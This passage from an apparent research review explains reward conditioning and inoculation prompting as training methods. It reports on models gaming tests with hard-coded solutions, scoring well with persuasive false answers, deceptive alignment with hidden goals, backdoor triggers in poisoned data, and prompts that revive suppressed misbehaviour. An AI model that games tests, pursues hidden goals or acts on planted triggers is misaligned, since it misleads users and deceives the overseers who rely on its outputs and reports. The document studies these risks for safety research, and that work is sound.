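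Unlike in return conditioning, where an agent given a low target return is meant to behave poorly, the agent here is meant to behave as well as possible at every setting. The setting determines what counts as good behaviour. This agent still learns by ordinary value-based reinforcement learning, which the method is not meant to replace.

The extra rewards are mainly meant to improve the agent on its original task. Across 23 simulated control tasks, they raised performance by about 10 per cent without extra interaction with the environment. On four tasks with a simulated dog, where the agent also learned from the rewards for standing, walking, trotting and running, it needed less than half as many steps to reach 80 per cent performance. The benefit disappeared in a small network, which probably lacked the capacity to estimate values for so many reward functions.

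The agent did worse on its main task when it also practised under alternative reward settings than when it practised only under the main one, though it still did slightly better than an agent trained on one reward. RC-GRPO benefits from varied attempts because it has to compare attempts within a group. A value-based method doesn't have to do this, and practising under other settings takes time away from the main task.

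The extra training also gave users some control. Nauman and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots by requesting alternatives such as a different running speed or standing height. Agents with the extra training scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent. Control was weaker for requests further from the main task, because the agent had rarely visited the situations it needed to learn from.

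## What are the safety gains and risks of training on labelled bad behaviour?

RC-GRPO teaches an agent to fail when its prompt contains the low-reward token, and SteerLM teaches a chatbot to write toxic answers when the user requests a high toxicity score. The argument for labelling such behaviour, rather than excluding it from training, is that the model learns to associate it with the label and behaves well when the label is absent. Experiments mostly support this, but the model retains the behaviour, and prompts that only loosely resemble the label can trigger it.

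### Labelling bad examples instead of deleting them

Deleting bad examples doesn't necessarily make a model safer. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on only the safest web text complied with more harmful requests than one trained on raw web text. Labels let a developer keep the bad examples and use them for detection, as Maini and colleagues did with the warning token. Training with Korbak and colleagues' marks also made small models more resistant to most of the hostile prompts.

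An accurate description in the prompt can also limit how far bad behaviour spreads. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes causes emergent misalignment, in which the model misbehaves in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on the same code answered ordinary questions normally if their training prompts had requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

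### Does conditioning exploit the scorer less?

A second safety argument is that conditioning is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with methods such as PPO. Giulio (2023), in *[Preprint] Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, connects this argument, from Charlie Steiner, with Korbak and colleagues' marks. The idea is that optimisation favours whatever scores highest, however strange, while a conditioned model reproduces the kind of answer that earned a given score in the data.

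*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* illustrates this with pictures of cats. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A model trained on captioned pictures produces a normal-looking cat when given the caption "cat".

The same applies to scored answers. Suppose 90 per cent of the recorded answers to a question are mediocre and score 5, and 9 per cent are good and score 9. The last 1 per cent are false, but so persuasive that the scorer gives them a 10. The table shows what an ideally trained model would write.

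| Target | Mediocre | Good | False but persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Request for at least 9 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 12% | 67% | 20% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Request for exactly 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Asking the model for a score of at least 9 keeps the good and false answers in their original proportions. This makes the model a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best few per cent of known options instead of taking the single best. Asking for exactly 10 is worse than either version of the KL penalty, so conditioning gives protection only when the requested score is modest.

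Repeated rounds of training can remove this protection. If the developer trains only on the new answers and again requests the top tenth, the false answers make up that entire tenth, so the model writes only false answers. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests always drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human examples. In this example, drawing half the data from the recorded answers would reduce the share of false answers after the second round from 100 to 55 per cent. The post also expresses the hope that new behaviour will appear slowly enough for people to notice it and mark it down.

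It proposes testing the idea by training a summarization model against a fixed reward model. Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran a similar comparison. Quark outscored PPO on the reward model, but GPT-4 usually chose PPO's summaries, which were longer. Conditioning over many rounds may therefore raise the score without improving quality.

Supporters also expect conditioning to preserve more variety in the model's text than RLHF does. Quark's results support this only when the model trains on every reward band. When Lu and colleagues trained on the top band alone, the text became much less varied.

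### Is a predictor safer than an agent?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make a broader case for conditioning in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in given circumstances, and they consider conditioning it the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from it. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and have the model predict the results a year later.

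Hubinger and colleagues' main reason concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal other than the intended one and behaves well in training only because doing so serves that goal. Training may favour this outcome when the intended goal is complicated and the hidden one is simple. They argue that prediction is a simple goal for a model that already understands the world, while "satisfy human preferences" takes far more information to specify. A hidden goal would therefore have less of an advantage in simplicity over prediction. The argument is theoretical and depends on how large language models work internally, which they say is uncertain.

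The argument only partly applies to reward conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues like that a Decision Transformer's user can request an exact level of reward, and so avoid accidentally asking for more ability than the model has. But they see no particular reason to expect supervised training to keep a predictor safe if the new data differ sharply from the pretraining data. Training a model on its own answers, as Quark and SteerLM's fourth step do, also makes it more likely to predict what an AI would write instead of what a person would.

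Reward conditioning also differs less from RLHF than it may seem. PPO with a KL penalty can have exactly the same target as conditioning on "good", so much of the difference depends on how far each method moves the model. A fair comparison would use equally useful models, since a less capable model is usually less dangerous however it was trained. A developer who tries hundreds of requests and keeps the one with the best scores is also optimising against the scorer.

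### What a high score doesn't guarantee

Asking a model for a 9 means asking for an answer that the scorer would mark 9, which may not be a good answer. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. If someone asks a predictor for a future in which the camera shows the diamond, a future in which a thief has stolen it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera also fits the request. Likewise, training for high helpfulness scores could produce a helpful model or one that only appears helpful.

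For RLHF, they suggest asking people how likely an answer is to have some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that the developer knows what the reward is meant to condition on. If that isn't possible, they recommend capping the reward, which limits how far training can move the model.

Requests for rewards beyond those in the training data are harder to interpret. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless user could request a reward far above anything in training, thereby asking for far more capability than the model has. They consider Decision Transformers more dangerous than ordinary RLHF when users are careless. The failures so far have looked more like poor performance than dangerous capability. Some of Peysakhovich and Berman's requests for unusual molecules gave worse results than no request at all. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for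 Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) finds in a theoretical analysis that requesting returns far from an agent's expected returns hinders agents that continue training on their own attempts. On Seaquest, however, an ambitious request produced a better score than any in the data, so extrapolation to greater ability is possible.

Someone could also set the scores maliciously. Chen and colleagues warned that people with bad intentions could design rewards that make a Decision Transformer behave in unintended ways, because it acts on the return someone requests. Suppose a collection has 20 answers correctly labelled 9, and an attacker adds five dangerous ones with the same label. A fifth of the model's examples of a 9 are then dangerous, even if the collection contains thousands of other answers. Preference-based training is open to the same kind of attack, but a few bad labels have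 unusual influence when they carry a rare top score.

### Restricting what users can request

Someone who wants toxic text from a reward-conditioned model can request it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this risk for SteerLM and propose restricting which attributes users may set. A company that runs the model on its own servers could fix toxicity at 0 and let users choose only humour or length. It would also have to stop users from typing a score line into their messages. With Quark, the developer can delete the reward tokens for the worst text before release.

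These restrictions offer little protection once a developer publishes the model's weights, because users then control the whole input and can train the model further. The harm a request can do also varies. SteerLM's answers were only slightly more toxic at the highest setting, while Luo and colleagues' model became much worse at mathematics when they requested bad answers.

Blocking the obviously harmful settings may not be enough. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a model asked only for the highest helpfulness was much less harmless than one trained with ordinary DPO. A user can therefore make a model less safe with a request that sounds reasonable. Developers may need to set a minimum level of harmlessness that applies whatever else the user chooses.

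### Asking for bad behaviour in training

In October 2025, two groups published inoculation prompting, a method for stopping a model from learning bad behaviour as a habit. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves the request out when using the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on programming solutions that cheat. For example, if the visible test checks that doubling 3 gives 6, a cheating solution returns 6 for every input. The researchers trained Qwen 2 7B on only such solutions, with prompts that asked for code that passes only the visible test. With two of the four prompts, the model then wrote more correct solutions than before training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write proper code without learning to cheat. Unrelated additions to the prompt, such as an instruction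 not to use C#, worked much less well.

The method also reduced three other faults: agreeing with users' wrong answers, writing abusive replies, and relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the effect can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often still used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, including one of insecure code.

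The researchers also tested the method on poisoned data, where half the examples contained a secret trigger followed by insecure code. Telling the model during training that it was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared largely disabled the trigger, and they didn't have to know what the token was. A developer who suspects tampering could use a similar prompt, though the prompt would have to describe the attack fairly accurately.

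Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the bad answer less surprising. Suppose a model cheats 1 per cent of the time on an ordinary prompt and 90 per cent of the time when asked to. The loss on a cheating answer is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. When the prompt asks for cheating, training therefore puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

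### How inoculation differs from reward tokens

Reward conditioning and inoculation both put a description of the behaviour in the training prompt, then change the prompt when the model is used. Tan and colleagues cite the work on labels in pretraining as related. But a reward-conditioned model also trains on good examples with good labels, so someone has to score the examples. Wichers and colleagues point out that inoculation needs no such labels, only a description of the unwanted behaviour. The drawback is that fine-tuning may never show the model how to behave without that description. Ordinary prompts then fall outside the fine-tuning data, and the developer relies on the model falling back on its earlier behaviour.

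The developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, and small changes in the prompt's wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" at making the model less likely to accept users' wrong answers. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly draws the bad behaviour from the untrained model. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how much it later helped ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, this method failed because the untrained model ignored the prompts.

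Inoculation also made two of the six tested models more willing to misbehave when asked. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, longer training sometimes weakened the benefit.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether models that seem safe still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. The table shows how often versions of GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions.

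| Training data | Cue added to the test | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Request to answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose | Similar wording about a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Hitler's biographical details, with inoculation | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

The first model had no inoculation prompt or reward labels, so ordinary training on mixed data can also produce hidden bad behaviour. In the third experiment, a model without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11 per cent of the time, so inoculation roughly halved the rate in normal use.

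That model was trained on answers that matched Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Most inoculated models did so at most 1 per cent of the time without the prompt, but nearly always when the researchers restored it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so these results may not be typical.

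According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. In that kind of training, the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. To get closer to those conditions, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by another model or by GPT-4.1 itself. When given the original prompt again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 21.6 per cent of the time after training on the other model's answers, and 11.6 per cent after training on its own. After training on its own answers, similar or opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment. In other tests, including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

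Developers could search for such triggers before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revive the behaviour produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity could help testers choose which prompts to try. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests whether further training can repair the problem by teaching the model to answer normally even when the inoculation prompt is present.

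SteerLM's labels could leak in a similar way, since requests for high and low toxicity differ in only one digit. But SteerLM trains on both, which gives the model practice in telling them apart, so it may be less prone to leakage than a model trained on only one prompt.

### A special token for bad behaviour

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) combined inoculation with something very like a reward token. A new token has no meaning at first, so it can't make bad behaviour less surprising. Tan and colleagues had already got round this by first teaching a model that "You are Bob" means answering in Spanish. The phrase then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A second phrase, which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well.

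O'Brien and colleagues gave their token a meaning by training a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode and behave normally elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model given the same prompts but not the documents or the token. Misalignment on other tests fell from 41 to 17 per cent. The model still learned harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German.

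A developer can block this token so that the model can't enter quarantine mode by writing it. But prompts similar to the training prompts still increased misalignment when the token was absent, and the benefits didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than this method did, worked about as well against broader misalignment, and preserved more of the harmless features.
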